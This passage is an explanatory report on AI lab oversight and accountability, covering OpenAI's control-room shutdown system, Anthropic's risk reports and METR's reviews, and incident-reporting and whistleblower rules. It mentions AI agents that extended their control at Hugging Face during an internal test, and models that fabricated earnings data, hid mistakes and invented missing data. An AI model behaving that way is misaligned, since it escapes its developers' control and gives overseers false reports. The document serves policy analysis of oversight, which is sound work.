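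Once staff decide to stop a job, a central system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Each time a job requests more output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). The cutoff can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, all requests are refused by default. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company was extending it to other research.

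The two half-hour periods and the 35 seconds come to about an hour. That would have been quick enough to matter in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to extend their control at Hugging Face. Nearly all of the hour is for finding and judging the problem, so making the halt instant, as OpenAI intends, would hardly shorten it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place offline and that a job stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

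These arrangements are in force, but they are company policy and OpenAI can change them. Others were only plans when OpenAI announced them. In August, it promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) as a goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced them and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use or public release.

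Anthropic, for example, has rechecked old work by searching its stored transcripts, and found four attacks on real organisations. The company also publishes periodic risk reports, and in August it raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed how much the company had revealed voluntarily, presuming that it had not left out the worst. Outside reviewers matter because readers cannot test that presumption themselves.

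### What an outside review can add

METR has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports, with very different levels of access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither.

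METR examined the research section of the August report much more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment took about half a year of one person's work, which is little for a large AI company, but few organisations have people who could do it.

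The review found a difference between the public and private versions of the report that readers of the public one could not have seen. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it suggested a wider margin below two than the private version did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

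Such a review is still not fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the data. KPMG similarly relied on data from Wirecard until it tried to reach the banks. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still give its main conclusions and disclose that there were important redactions. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting only Anthropic's.

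### Rules on reporting incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, several of which involved false reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that one model fabricated earnings data when it could not find the real figures, and that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it. When OpenAI disclosed the incidents, it also set itself deadlines for future disclosures, some of which also have deadlines set by law.

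| Rule | Who gets the report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure policy | The public | 6 business days if ready to disclose, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | In force, voluntary |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | State emergency services office | 15 days after discovery | In force, binding |
| The same act, where there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | In force, binding |
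| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force, binding |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The same | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | In force for companies that sign it |

All of these deadlines depend on the company knowing that something has happened, so they cannot shorten the unwarned period. They might not have shortened the warned period much in OpenAI's case either, because a regulator might not agree that the company had discovered an incident when one team noticed the agents' messages. A legal duty to record the date of the first warning would make such delays easier to see.

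The thresholds are also high. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A research assistant that invented earnings figures would not normally qualify. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and TensorFeed notes that its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. They observe that new laws increasingly use such documents to hold companies to account, so it matters how precisely a company words its commitments.

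In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The processes it describes apply to OpenAI's released models and, only in some cases, to those it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that automated monitors, employees and users can all start an incident response under the company's plan.

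### Protection for people who report problems

OpenAI's September policy lets any employee flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers overrule them. This helps when a manager ignores a warning, but not when senior leaders would rather keep an incident quiet.

California's act legally protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But people outside the safety team often notice the problem first. An intern working on something else made the discovery that ended Woods's career. Employees in other jobs have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

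The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, though the feedback can be much less than an investigation. An employer that then punishes the person who reported must prove it had another reason. Neither the directive nor the Californian act entitles whistleblowers to a share of any fine, so an employee who gives up a very well-paid job to report a problem may get nothing in return.
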